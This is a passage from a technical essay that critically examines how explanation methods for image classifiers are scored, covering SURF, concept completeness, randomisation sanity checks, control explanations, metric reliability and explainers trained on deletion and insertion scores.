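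This is a surprisingly small loss, given the large reconstruction error that Fel and colleagues measured for NMF at the last hidden layer. PCA's error there was nearly as large, at 0.54. Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, help to explain how a poor reconstruction can still give nearly the right output. For a single logit with weight vector $w$, they prove that

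$$\text{MCE} \le \text{FE} \le \lVert w \rVert \cdot \text{RE}.$$

RE is the root-mean-square error of the rebuilt activations, and FE is the resulting error in the logit. MCE is the error that would remain with the best possible mapping from the concepts to the output. In tests at the last hidden layer of a ResNet-50, FE was only about a quarter of its upper limit, because most of the reconstruction error lay in directions that hardly affect the output.

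Kůr and colleagues also trained new mappings from the concepts to the output, and these reduced the error by at most about 9%. So at this layer, a learned mapping like ConceptSHAP's may improve little on plain reconstruction. The comparison isn't exact, because they measured errors in the output and ConceptSHAP measures accuracy.

### SURF: adding up the explanation's own numbers

Kumar and Ahuja point out that neither ConceptSHAP's surrogate nor ICE's uses the concept importances, so a method could report wrong ones and get the same score. Their alternative is Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF), which computes each class's logit from the explanation alone, apart from the network's bias term $b_k$:

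$$\hat y_k = b_k + \sum_j R_{jk}\, u_{jk}$$

Here $u_{jk}$ is the activation of concept $j$ for class $k$, and $R_{jk}$ is its importance. SURF compares the results with the network's logits $y_k$ and probabilities $p_k$ over all $C$ classes:

$$\text{SURF}_{\text{MAE}} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{k=1}^{C} |y_k - \hat y_k|, \qquad \text{SURF}_{\text{EMD}} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{C} |p_k - \hat p_k|$$

Both errors are averages over images, and lower is better. If the network's probabilities are 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04 and the surrogate's are 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, the probability error is 0.20, so a fifth of the probability is on the wrong classes. Kumar and Ahuja use both errors because averaging over logits reduces the weight of the predicted class, while the probabilities mostly reflect it.

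To compare how complex the surrogates are, they count the arithmetic operations for one concept per class: 200 for SURF, about 614,000 for ICE and 205 million for ConceptSHAP. The figure for ICE is misleading, though. Write $w_k$ for the weights of class $k$ in the last layer and $v_{jk}$ for the concept directions. Since the reconstruction and the last layer are both linear,

$$w_k \cdot \sum_j u_{jk}v_{jk} = \sum_j (w_k \cdot v_{jk})\, u_{jk}.$$

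ICE's surrogate is therefore the same kind of sum as SURF's, with $w_k \cdot v_{jk}$ as the importances. If the tester computes these once, ICE also needs only 200 operations. The difference is that ICE's surrogate gets its importances from the network, while SURF's uses the ones the explanation reports. This is a good reason to use SURF for testing importances, but it doesn't make ICE's surrogate complex.

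Kumar and Ahuja reject deletion scores such as C-Deletion. They object that nobody knows how to delete a concept completely without affecting others, and that deletion can create activations that no real image produces. They cite an attack on attribution methods in which researchers changed a model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs to hide its reliance on an undesirable feature.

These objections are strong for the middle layers of a network but weaker for the last layer, because that layer is linear. SURF applies only to the last layer. It also uses zero as its reference value, since a concept with zero activation adds nothing to the sum. In the previous section's Pomeranian photograph, the contributions of face, grass and fur added up to 6.5 relative to zero but only 1.5 relative to the average Pomeranian. Under SURF, the second explanation would have an error of 5.0 unless the tester also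 added the average Pomeranian's logit.

### The randomisation test

To compare the scores themselves, Kumar and Ahuja built an explanation that is perfect by construction. They used a ResNet-50 trained on Caltech-101, a collection of photographs in 101 classes. Each class gets one concept, which has the same direction as the class's weight vector in the last layer and an importance equal to that vector's length. They then replaced the importances with random numbers, and later the directions as well. A sound score should get worse as the explanation becomes more random. The table gives the probability error for each surrogate, including two versions of ConceptSHAP's surrogate that differ in how they train the mapping.

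| Explanation | SURF | ICE | ConceptSHAP, cross-entropy | ConceptSHAP, absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0 | 0 | 0.865 | 0.883 |
| Random importances | 0.862 | 0 | 0.865 | 0.883 |
| Random importances and concepts | 0.883 | 0.882 | 0.125 | 0.883 |

ICE's score stays perfect when the importances are random because its surrogate doesn't use them. One ConceptSHAP variant gives a fully random explanation a better score than the perfect one. Only SURF's score worsens at each step from the perfect explanation to random importances to a fully random explanation.

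SURF's jump from 0 to 0.862 is less impressive than it looks. With one concept per class, random importances can't put a class's concepts in the wrong order and only rescale its logit. Kumar and Ahuja drew the random importances from between 0 and 1, which left the true class's logit off by 83% on average. This suggests the importances were only about a sixth of the correct size. The surrogate still picked the network's class for 97.5% of images, so much of the probability error probably comes from logits that are too small. Shuffling the true importances between classes would be a better test, because it would keep their overall size.

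ConceptSHAP failed on the perfect explanation even though an exact solution almost certainly exists. The mapping could multiply each concept activation by a fixed vector $z$ that satisfies $w_k \cdot z = \lVert w_k \rVert$ for every class, which is 101 equations with 2,048 unknowns. Training didn't find such a solution, perhaps because it started with a learning rate of 0.1, which is high for the optimiser used. This is still a problem for a learned surrogate, since a bad score may only mean that the training went badly.

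The "improvement" to 0.125 applies to the probabilities, while the average logit error rose from 1.97 to 168.2. Probabilities can improve while logits get worse because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Kumar and Ahuja also gave the mapping only one class's concept at a time, whereas Yeh and colleagues gave it all the concepts together. When the mapping receives all the concepts, a good score for random directions could be correct, because many random directions together can preserve a lot of information about the activations. Completeness measures that information, whether or not the concepts are meaningful to people.

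### The benchmark

Kumar and Ahuja then scored seven concept methods on the same ResNet-50 with five concepts per class. *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (2023) introduced MCD, which represents a concept by several directions instead of one. HU-MCD, a variant of MCD, finds concepts in image segments. CDISCO finds directions with a singular value decomposition, which is closely related to PCA.

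| Method | Probability error | Logit error | Same top class as the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.195 | 1.04 | 99.2% |
| HU-MCD | 0.384 | 1.97 | 99.7% |
| MCD | 0.426 | 2.60 | 99.4% |
| ICE | 0.628 | 3.33 | 98.9% |
| CRAFT | 0.878 | 3.19 | 90.6% |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.882 | 3.28 | 6.3% |
| CDISCO | 0.932 | 3.40 | 0.2% |

HU-MCD had the highest agreement on the top class, followed by MCD and the sparse autoencoder. But these three and ICE were within 0.8 percentage points of each other, while their probability errors ranged from 0.195 to 0.628. The sparse autoencoder also had the lowest probability error on two other networks, a VGG11 and an InceptionV3, although another method agreed more often with the top class on each. On the VGG11, ICE had the second-best probability error but the worst logit error, so SURF's own two measures can also rank methods differently.

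Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the methods is faithful, but they don't say how small the error would have to be for a method to count as faithful. On a network that estimates people's ages, the sparse autoencoder's surrogate gave estimates that differed from the network's by 3.67 years on average. The network itself was off by 5.14 years, so whether 3.67 is too much depends on what the explanation is for.

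CRAFT's results suggest that its importance scores are in the wrong units for reproducing logits. Its surrogate picks the right class for 90.6% of images, but its probability error of 0.878 is almost the same as that of a fully random explanation. Logits that are in the right order but far too small would produce both results, because the probabilities would be nearly equal for all classes. CRAFT measures importance with Sobol indices, which represent shares of the output's variance, and there is no reason to expect that multiplying them by activations gives logits.

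Changing the units of the importances can greatly increase the error. In the first section's Pomeranian example, the explanation's total of 5.0 was close to the network's logit of 5.2. If a method divided the importances of face and fur, 5 and 2, by their sum to present them as shares, the total would be 0.71. The relative importance of face and fur would be the same, but the error would grow from 0.2 to about 4.5.

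Neither Sobol indices nor CRAFT's activations can be negative, so CRAFT's sum can never count against a class. This may be why CRAFT agreed only 19.6% of the time with a network that predicts facial attributes, when a coin flip would agree about 50% of the time. Most people lack most of the attributes, such as grey hair, but CRAFT's surrogate can only add evidence that an attribute is present.

Kumar and Ahuja would reply that SURF uses what the user sees, and that an explanation has failed if its numbers don't reproduce the output. That is reasonable for a method that presents its importances as weights, but less so for one that only claims to rank concepts. They also adapted MCD and HU-MCD to the test by setting their importances to $w_k \cdot v_{jk}$, which are exactly the weights the surrogate needs. For ICE they used "the TCAV method". In the ICE paper this is an average derivative,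 which at the last layer equals $w_k \cdot v_{jk}$, whereas the usual TCAV score at that layer can only be 0 or 1.

Kůr and colleagues prove that when the last layer and the reconstruction are both linear, Gradient×Input and Occlusion give contributions that sum exactly to the rebuilt logit, so any remaining error comes from the reconstruction. This suggests a way to separate the effect of bad concepts from that of badly scaled importances. Scoring every method with these contributions, and again with its own importances, would show how much of CRAFT's error is due to its concepts.

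### Asking each class's concepts about every class

Most of the methods find a class's concepts using only images of that class, but SURF measures how well those concepts predict the class's logit on all images. For example, the "tennis ball" concepts must predict the tennis-ball logit for a photograph of a Pomeranian, even though the method fitted them only to images of tennis balls. The logit error covers 101 classes, 100 of which the network didn't choose.

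Kumar and Ahuja give this as one reason for the low scores. The other is that most of the methods don't select concepts by how well they reproduce the logits. They include all classes in the score because an explanation can get the predicted class's logit right and still get the others wrong. If the Pomeranian concepts add up to 5.0 but the concepts for a similar breed add up to 5.1, the explanation doesn't show why the network predicted "Pomeranian". But someone who only wants to know what raised the Pomeranian logit doesn't need the tennis-ball concepts, and the benchmark doesn't report the error for the predicted class alone.

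The choice favours the sparse autoencoder, whose concepts are shared by all classes. Kumar and Ahuja gave it 505 directions, the same total as five for each of the 101 classes, and allowed five to be active at a time. It was trained on images of every class, so it isn't applied to unfamiliar images as the class-specific methods are. Sharing concepts doesn't guarantee a good score, since ConceptSHAP's are also shared and it did very badly.

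MCD and HU-MCD have another advantage because each of their five concepts can contain several directions. The surrogate gives every direction its own importance, so the user would have to add up more than five products. But Kumar and Ahuja removed the remainder that both methods normally include, which contains everything the concepts leave out. With the remainder, MCD would reproduce the logits exactly, but a user could not interpret the remainder itself.

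### How many concepts to show

People can keep only a few items in mind at once, so a shorter explanation may be worth some loss of faithfulness. Researchers have mostly set the number of concepts by convention, for example at 10 for ICE and 25 for CRAFT. Kumar and Ahuja propose choosing the number with SURF, by adding concepts until the error stops falling.

Only two of the seven methods, MCD and HU-MCD, improved steadily as the number of concepts grew and then levelled off. The sparse autoencoder improved at first and then fluctuated, while ICE, CRAFT, ConceptSHAP and CDISCO improved only slightly or got worse on at least one of the two errors. HU-MCD was more faithful than MCD with few concepts, but MCD overtook it as more were added. The HU-MCD paper had claimed greater faithfulness based on a deletion test, but SURF supports this only for explanations with few concepts.

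SURF's result for ICE seems odd at first, because Zhang and colleagues found that ICE's outputs got closer to the network's as they added concepts. But their score used the true class's logit and took the correct weights from the network. SURF's result could therefore be due to the other 100 classes or to the importances, and a curve of error against the number of concepts can't show which.

### Correct totals from wrong explanations

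The perfect explanation in the randomisation test also shows that an uninformative explanation can get a perfect SURF score. This explanation's only concept for each class is the class's own weight vector. In effect, the explanation is that the network chose "Pomeranian" because the activations point in the "Pomeranian" direction. No explanation could be shorter or have a lower error, but the user learns nothing from it about faces or fur. Kumar and Ahuja accept that SURF doesn't measure whether an explanation is understandable, and say that researchers should test this separately.

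A more serious problem is that wrong importances can also give the right total. Suppose the logit is five times the activation of "face" and doesn't depend on "muzzle", but the two concepts always have equal activations in real photographs. An explanation that gives "muzzle" an importance of 5 and "face" an importance of 0 predicts every logit correctly, so it gets a perfect SURF score. Setting only the "muzzle" activation to zero would expose the mistake, because the logit wouldn't change. Kumar and Ahuja object to this kind of test because no photograph produces that combination of activations, but only such a combination can show which of the two concepts the logit depends on.

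Removal can also be used at earlier layers, where SURF doesn't apply because the output is no longer a linear function of the concepts. Kumar and Ahuja leave that extension to future work. Kůr and colleagues give an upper limit on the error for the nonlinear case, but when they tested it with a nonlinear reconstruction, the limit was 100 to 1,000 times larger than the actual error.

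## Control explanations and tests of the metrics

RISE has a deletion score of 0.108 on a ResNet-50, which is hard to interpret without a comparison. If removing pixels in random order also scored about 0.11, RISE's ranking of pixels would be nearly useless, but if random order scored 0.40, the ranking would contain a lot of information. A raw score depends partly on how easily the network loses confidence when any pixels are removed, and we can estimate that part with a control explanation, such as a random order.

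For images, useful controls include a random map, a centred blob and an edge map. A random map uses neither the network nor the image. A centred blob, whose relevance falls with distance from the middle, scores well on photographs because the subject is often in the middle. An edge map marks where brightness changes sharply, so it uses the image but not the network. A method that beats only the random map may be highlighting only the middle of the image or the outlines in it. TCAV's random concepts and the random importances in the test of SURF are similar controls for concepts.

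### Measuring the gain over a control

The simplest way to report a gain is to subtract the control's score. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, scored 100 random orders for every image and subtracted their average. But the same difference can be large or small depending on how much improvement was possible. If $R$ is the average deletion score of random orders, $D$ the method's score and $D^*$ the score of the best order anyone has found, the share of the possible improvement is

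$$G = \frac{R - D}{R - D^*}.$$

A random order scores 0, the best order found scores 1, and any order worse than random scores below 0. Here is an invented example in which a method gets the same raw score with two replacement values.

| Replacement value | Random order | Edge map | Method | Best order found | $G$, edge map | $G$, method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
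| Black | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

With a blur baseline, the method achieves 75% of the possible improvement, but an edge map achieves 63% without using the network. With a black baseline, the edge map does better than the method.

Nobody can try every order of thousands of pixels, so $D^*$ has to come from a search, such as removing whichever block lowers the output most at each step. If someone later finds a better order, every method's $G$ falls, so a paper should describe the search used.

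When an edge map scores well on a metric, a similar score for an attribution method is weak evidence that the method reveals anything about this particular network. The metric may still be sound, because networks do use edges, and removing them may lower the output.

### When random order wins

*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (Wang and Wang, 2022) compared random removal with several attribution methods on ImageNet photographs. Early in the test, random removal lowered a VGG-16's output faster than Grad-CAM's ranking did. The gradient and guided backpropagation also beat Grad-CAM. Like random removal, these two methods remove scattered pixels, while Grad-CAM removes whole patches.

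Wang and Wang devised reference pixel-flipping to separate the damage done by removing scattered pixels from the damage done by losing important ones. They take the $N$ pixels that Grad-CAM ranks highest and remove $n$ of them at random. This is the same as ordinary random removal when $N$ is the whole image, and the same as ordinary Grad-CAM removal when $N = n$. Each of Grad-CAM's top $n$ pixels is removed with probability $n/N$. With $n$ = 9,000 and $N$ = 12,000, the removed pixels therefore overlap with Grad-CAM's top 9,000 by 75% on average.

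$N$ ranged from 15,000 to 30,000, out of about 50,000 pixels in the image. Every mixture lowered the output faster than both random removal and Grad-CAM. The advantage over random removal is good evidence that the area Grad-CAM highlights matters to the network, because the mixture's pixels are less scattered than random ones and removing them still lowers the output faster.

The advantage over Grad-CAM is harder to interpret. Wang and Wang attribute it to the isolation of the pixels, but the mixture also removes pixels across more of the object. If the network can recognise a dog from either its face or its legs, damaging both may disrupt recognition more than erasing the face alone. Wang and Wang acknowledge that changing any one of the area, isolation or number of pixels affects the others.

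A fairer control for Grad-CAM would be a map with the same coarse shape, such as the Grad-CAM map of a different photograph. It would remove similar patches and have the same bias, if any, toward the middle of the image, but it would contain no information about the test photograph.

A method can also fail to beat random order because of how the test treats negative relevance. Hooker and colleagues reported that many popular methods did no better than random under ROAR, which retrains the network after removing the top-ranked pixels. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, by Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, attributes this partly to the pixels that ROAR leaves behind. Suppose white fur is evidence for "Pomeranian" but stronger evidence for "Samoyed". Its relevance to the probability of "Pomeranian" may then be negative, so ROAR removes it last, and the retrained network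 can learn to recognise Pomeranians by their fur.

In one test, Cai and colleagues used Integrated Gradients to choose 90% of the pixels to remove. When they ranked pixels by absolute relevance, the retrained network's accuracy was 6% below that for random removal, so the method now beat the control. They prefer a different test, which keeps the top-ranked pixels and removes the rest. But an edge map would probably do well in that test too, because the pixels it keeps trace the object's outline, so a method would need to do more than beat random order there.

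### Randomising the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) applied a control to the network instead of the map. They replaced the network's trained weights with random ones, starting at the output and working back towards the input, and compared the new maps with the originals. A map that stays the same after all the trained weights have been replaced can't explain what the network learned.

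Gradient maps and Grad-CAM changed, so they passed. Guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM hardly changed. Their maps also looked the most like the output of an edge detector. Yang and Kim's pasted-dog experiment gave a similar result for guided backpropagation, which barely responded to how useful the dog was.

Gradient×Input and Integrated Gradients passed or failed depending on how Adebayo and colleagues measured similarity. The rank correlation between the maps before and after randomisation stayed high with absolute values but fell to zero almost immediately with signed values. With absolute values, people could also still make out a bird in the map after several blocks of layers were randomised.

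This is because the input is a factor in both methods. An example is a linear model with four pixels of brightness 0, 0.1, 0.8 and 1.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained weights | 3 | −2 | 1 | 2 |
| Gradient×Input | 0 | −0.2 | 0.8 | 2 |
| Random weights | −1 | 1 | −2 | 1.5 |
| Gradient×Input | 0 | 0.1 | −1.6 | 1.5 |

The rank correlation between the two maps is 0.8 with absolute values and 0.2 with signs. Dark pixels get little relevance whatever the weights are, so the image is visible in both maps. This is correct for a method that measures contributions relative to black. A high correlation of absolute values therefore isn't by itself a reason to reject the method, but it does make resemblance to a bird a poor way to judge the map.

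Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of them. On a handwritten 0, guided backpropagation still gave positive relevance to most of the digit, although the network had learned nothing general about zeros.

Later work has found more ways in which the result depends on the set-up. Wickstrøm and colleagues cite studies in which it changed with the normalisation of the maps, the order of randomisation and the similarity measure. The similarity measure also matters in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), which reports more similarity between its maps before and after randomisation with Pearson correlation than with rank correlation.

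A more basic problem is that random maps pass the test. If a method draws a new random map every time, its maps before and after randomisation have a correlation of about zero, which is the best possible result. One fix is to also run the method twice on the trained network and require those two maps to agree. This rules out maps that are redrawn every time, but not a method that uses the network's weights to seed a random number generator. Such a method explains nothing, yet its map would be identical on every run of the trained network and completely different after randomisation.

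The test can therefore rule out a method for tasks such as debugging, but it can't show that a method is right. Adebayo and colleagues accordingly present it as a check to run before using a method. The low similarity supports only the claim that the maps depend on the weights, although *Disentangling Visual Transformers* takes it to suggest that the highlighted regions are what the model sees.

### Do the metrics give consistent results?

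Tomsett and colleagues tested metrics with methods from psychology, where researchers check whether different examiners give the same people similar marks. They trained a small network on CIFAR-10 to 86% accuracy and scored explanations of its outputs on all 10,000 test images. They produced the explanations with Saliency, Gradient×Input, DeepSHAP (which approximates Shapley values) and deep Taylor decomposition (a relative of layer-wise relevance propagation), and used an edge map as a control.

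The metrics were AOPC with the most relevant pixels removed first, AOPC with the least relevant removed first, and the correlation between each pixel's relevance and the effect of changing it alone. For each metric, pixels were replaced with either the dataset mean or random colours.

Their main question was whether a metric ranks the methods in the same order on different images. Krippendorff's alpha measures this:

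$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the disagreement between the images' rankings and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means the rankings are identical for every image, and 0 means they agree no more than random rankings. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The AOPC values in the table are for 100 removed pixels, about a tenth of the image.

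| Metric | Mean colour, with edge map | Mean colour, without | Random colours, with edge map | Random colours, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOPC, most relevant first | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| AOPC, least relevant first | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Single-pixel correlation | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

Even the highest value is well below 0.65. Including the edge map raises alpha in most cases because its rank is more consistent than those of the real methods. Alpha therefore also depends on which explanations are compared.

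A low alpha means that the average ranking poorly predicts which method will score best on the next image. The metric may still be accurate, because the best method may differ between images. For example, Integrated Gradients with a black reference input could work well on bright objects and badly on black ones, so an accurate metric would rank it differently across images. Two equally good methods would also swap places in the ranking at random.

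The edge map had one of the two best scores in the test that removes the least relevant pixels first. Tomsett and colleagues explain that it ranks large areas of even colour lowest, and painting these with the mean colour removes little information. Gradient×Input and DeepSHAP did worse than random order in this test, although they had the best scores in the other one. Their lowest-ranked pixels are those with negative relevance, whose removal should raise the output. But on 59% of the images the network was already more than 99% confident, so its output had almost no room to rise. On the 1,600 images where confidence was at most 80%, both methods beat random order.

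Tomsett and colleagues also correlated the metrics' scores across images and concluded that the metrics don't measure the same thing. A high AOPC is good when the most relevant pixels are removed first and bad when the least relevant are removed first, so the two scores should correlate negatively if both measure faithfulness. But for DeepSHAP the correlation was +0.77, likely because the network loses confidence in some images whichever pixels are removed. Subtracting each image's score for random removal before computing the correlation would remove much of this effect.

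Fragile images also complicate another of their checks, which tests whether different methods score high on the same images. For AOPC with the most relevant pixels first, the average correlation between methods was 0.47 to 0.67 without the edge map. But a metric that ignored the explanation and returned only the network's confidence in the original image would get a perfect 1. Fresz and colleagues, who reuse both checks, note that reliability doesn't guarantee validity.

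The study covers one small network, and Tomsett and colleagues say its results show what can happen but may not hold in every case. *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification* (2023) proposes changing how the network is trained to raise alpha. That may make a benchmark more consistent, but people who need to explain an existing network can't use the method without replacing it.

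### Choosing the settings after seeing the results

A control can't protect against a researcher who tries many versions of a metric and publishes the most flattering one. Wickstrøm and colleagues simulated this by searching over metric settings, and could make any of three methods win on chest X-rays. They searched either for the settings that gave a chosen method its best score or for those that put it furthest ahead of its competitors. The table shows results from the second kind of search on 500 chest X-rays; lower scores are better.

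| Settings | Layer-wise relevance propagation | Saliency | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 21.31 | 23.28 | 22.06 |
| Chosen to favour layer-wise relevance propagation | 43.53 | 47.42 | 45.30 |
| Chosen to favour Saliency | 25.86 | 19.61 | 19.99 |
| Chosen to favour KernelSHAP | 26.42 | 19.95 | 19.55 |

KernelSHAP and Saliency are so close in the last two rows that another sample of X-rays might reverse them.

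Comparing the scores with that of a random order would have made some of the other results less alarming. On handwritten digits, the settings that favoured KernelSHAP lowered the scores of all three methods to about 48% of their standard values. The search had probably doubled the block size, which halves the number of steps that contribute to the score. The random order's score would then have halved too, so each method's gain over it would hardly have changed as a share of the possible improvement. The reversals on the X-rays would remain, because subtracting the same random score from every method's score can't change their ranking.

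### Methods trained on the metric

Researchers can also train an explanation to score well on a fixed metric. *Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate network, the explainer, to produce maps with low deletion and high insertion scores. Sorting pixels by relevance provides no gradient for training, because a tiny change in relevance usually leaves the order and the score unchanged. The method, called AHA, replaces the sort with a smooth approximation in which a region can be partly removed.

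The area under an insertion curve is the average output over all numbers of restored pixels. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) uses this fact to train an explainer. Its method, Ra-NEM, picks a number $k$ at random, keeps the $k$ top-ranked pixels and rewards the explainer if the network still predicts the same class. Over many random values of $k$, this improves the area under the whole curve.

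Both methods do well on the scores they were trained for. Ra-NEM had the best difference between insertion and deletion scores on three of four networks, but came fifth on VGG16, 0.139 behind RISE. The table gives AHA's results on a vision transformer. TIS scores random sets of image patches, while MDA searches for the best-scoring order separately for each image. MAS and ROAD are the magnitude-aligned and neighbour-filling tests from earlier sections. The table reports both as differences, where higher is better.

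| Method | Deletion | Insertion | MAS | ROAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIS | 0.142 | 0.638 | 0.230 | 0.543 |
| MDA | 0.156 | 0.611 | 0.497 | 0.498 |
| AHA | 0.138 | 0.611 | 0.471 | 0.555 |
| AHA, three refinement steps | 0.122 | 0.649 | not reported | not reported |

The scores in AHA's third row come from images that were not used to train the explainer, so they show that it learned something general about which removals lower this network's output. The refinement steps in the last row optimise the explainer on the test image using the same two scores, so the resulting improvement shows only that the optimisation worked.

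Schinagl and colleagues ran the MAS and ROAD tests to check that AHA's success wasn't an artefact of its training. ROAD is the better check, because it fills in the removed parts of the input in a way that AHA's training didn't use. AHA's lead over TIS on ROAD is small. MAS is built from the same insertion and deletion curves that two of the methods optimise, so their large lead on it is less surprising.

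AHA also beat TIS and came close to MDA when the maps were compared with outlines of the objects. This check is weak for a different reason. AHA's explainer processes the image with DINOv3, a large vision network separate from the classifier, so it could have learned to outline whatever object matches the class name. Such outlines would give good overlap and decent deletion scores for almost any accurate classifier.

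One of their own experiments shows how this can go wrong. They retrained the classifier on images in which every pair of sunglasses came with a small white circle, and it learned to rely on the circle. The explainer, trained for the old classifier, still highlighted the usual features of sunglasses. Its only inputs are the image and the class, so its map can't change when the classifier does. After a few refinement steps with the new classifier, the map moved to the circle. The refinement is therefore more useful for finding this kind of shortcut than its effect on the deletion score suggests.

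Ra-NEM's explainer uses the hidden layers of the network it explains, so its maps change with the network. Møller and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.051 after randomising the weights, and conclude that Ra-NEM hasn't just learned to outline the object. I don't think that follows, because an explainer that had learned to find outlines in the trained network's hidden layers would also fail once those layers contained noise. Training Ra-NEM on Yang and Kim's scene classifier would be a better test, since an explainer that outlined the pasted dog would then be wrong.

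The other checks on Ra-NEM are less independent than they appear. Ra-NEM needed to remove only 16.8% of the image to change a ResNet-50's answer, compared with 24.2% for RISE, but this is another deletion test with zero as the replacement value, which was also used in Ra-NEM's training. Ra-NEM was the most stable method when a little noise was added to the input, but this doesn't show that its maps are correct, since a map that never changed would be perfectly stable. On a ConvNeXt network, it scored best with zero, blur and noise as replacement values, but its training had used versions of all three.

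Cai and colleagues cite a later paper by Wang and Wang for the general objection that an order can maximise the change in output without reflecting how the model behaves. Schinagl and colleagues trained on blocks of pixels partly to avoid a version of this problem, in which an explainer that ranked single pixels could exploit weaknesses in the classifier's architecture.

Someone who only wants to know which removals lower the output can still use these methods, because they are trained to find those removals. They also help with the calculation at the start of this section, because an order found by an optimiser is a good candidate for $D^*$.

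## How results change when the same methods are scored in different ways

In the tests of AHA without refinement, the ranking of the three methods depended on the score, although the network was the same throughout.

Kendall's rank correlation, $\tau$, measures how far two such rankings agree. For each pair of methods, either both scores put the two in the same order or they put them in opposite orders. If there are $p$ pairs of the first kind and $q$ of the second, and no ties, then

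$$\tau = \frac{p - q}{p + q}.$$

Suppose one score ranks four methods in the order RISE, Grad-CAM, Saliency, Occlusion. Four methods make six pairs.

| Order under a second score | Pairs reversed | $\tau$ |
|---|---|---|
| RISE, Grad-CAM, Occlusion, Saliency | 1 | 0.67 |
| Grad-CAM, RISE, Saliency, Occlusion | 1 | 0.67 |
| Grad-CAM, Saliency, Occlusion, RISE | 3 | 0 |
| Occlusion, Saliency, Grad-CAM, RISE | 6 | −1 |

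The first two rows have the same $\tau$, but only the second changes which method ranks first. Someone choosing a method therefore needs to see the rankings as well as $\tau$. High values also occur easily by chance when there are few methods. Of the 24 possible orders of four methods, four have a $\tau$ of at least 0.67.

Spearman's correlation, the other common measure, uses the distances between ranks. It gives 0.8 for the first two rows and −0.2 for the third, so values of the two measures aren't interchangeable.

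### Fourteen scores for the same explanations

Stassin, Englebert and colleagues (2023), in *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods*, applied 14 scores to nine attribution methods and three controls (a random map, an edge map and a centred blob). They used 2,000 ImageNet photographs with a ResNet-50 and a VGG-16, and 2,000 CIFAR-10 images with another ResNet-50. They averaged each score over the images, ranked the twelve explanations by each score, and computed $\tau$ between the rankings. They call two scores potentially redundant if $\tau$ is above 0.9, which means that at most three of the 66 pairs of explanations are reversed.

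Two scores for how concentrated a relevance map is gave nearly identical results, with a $\tau$ between 0.94 and 1. So did two scores for how much a map changes when the input changes slightly, with a $\tau$ between 0.88 and 1. Scores for different properties weren't significantly correlated with each other, as expected, since a map can be concentrated and stable without being correct.

No two of the six faithfulness scores were significantly correlated on all three combinations of network and dataset, although all six are meant to measure the same property. The closest pair was faithfulness correlation and a version of it that compares each feature's relevance with the fall in output. Their correlations on ImageNet were 0.82 and 0.73.

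Pixel-flipping and a score called Selectivity are almost the same test, but Selectivity removes square patches. On ImageNet, pixel-flipping removed about 224 pixels per step from anywhere in the image, and Selectivity removed 196 pixels in one block. The amounts are similar, so the main difference is whether the pixels are next to each other. On CIFAR-10, where a patch was only 2×2 pixels, the two scores had a $\tau$ of 0.79. With at least one of the ImageNet networks, the correlation wasn't significant. Stassin and colleagues say that gradient methods, which produce scattered maps, usually beat all others on such scores, and advise using the scores only to compare methods with similar maps.

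They also varied the replacement value, using black, white and two kinds of noise. For Selectivity, $\tau$ between the rankings stayed above 0.85 for every pair of values. Rankings from the other scores changed more, and for pixel-flipping $\tau$ sometimes fell below 0.2, which fits the unstable deletion rankings that Picard and colleagues found. Replacing scattered pixels leaves most of the picture readable, so the network's response to the replacement value may affect the score more than it does when patches are replaced.

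Selectivity's steadiness doesn't make it valid, though. With ResNet-50, it was one of two scores that ranked the random map well. Stassin and colleagues expected faithfulness scores to rank all three controls near the bottom, but none did so on every network and dataset. Their expectation is fair for the random map but less so for the blob, which often covers the subject.

One of their examples of instability may be weaker than it looks. The correlation between pixel-flipping and a monotonicity score was −0.67 with white replacement and −0.01 with uniform noise. But lower scores are better for pixel-flipping, while higher scores are better for monotonicity. If they correlated the raw scores, as they describe, −0.67 means that the two metrics gave mostly similar rankings of the methods.

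### Correlating over images or over methods

Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022) seem to contradict this result in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*. They scored 14 methods on eight datasets, using 256 correctly classified images from each, and replaced pixels with the dataset mean, noise or a blur. On ImageNet, the correlations between scores computed with different replacement values were 0.75 to 0.87 for deletion and 0.54 to 0.89 for insertion. They conclude that the different versions of a score are largely redundant and recommend choosing one replacement value in advance, whereas Stassin and colleagues recommend using several.

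Stassin and colleagues correlated rankings of methods, while Gevaert and colleagues correlated each method's scores over the images and then averaged the results over the methods. Here are invented deletion scores for two methods on three images.

| Method | Black replacement | Blur replacement |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10, 0.30, 0.50 | 0.20, 0.40, 0.60 |
| B | 0.15, 0.35, 0.55 | 0.15, 0.35, 0.55 |

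For each method, both replacement values put the images in the same order, so the correlation that Gevaert and colleagues use is 1. But method A scores better with black, and method B scores better with blur. As in the tests by Tomsett and colleagues, a high correlation may only reflect how fragile each image is, so it doesn't show that one replacement value is enough for ranking methods. There may still be other good reasons to pick a single value, such as a plain background that every image shares.

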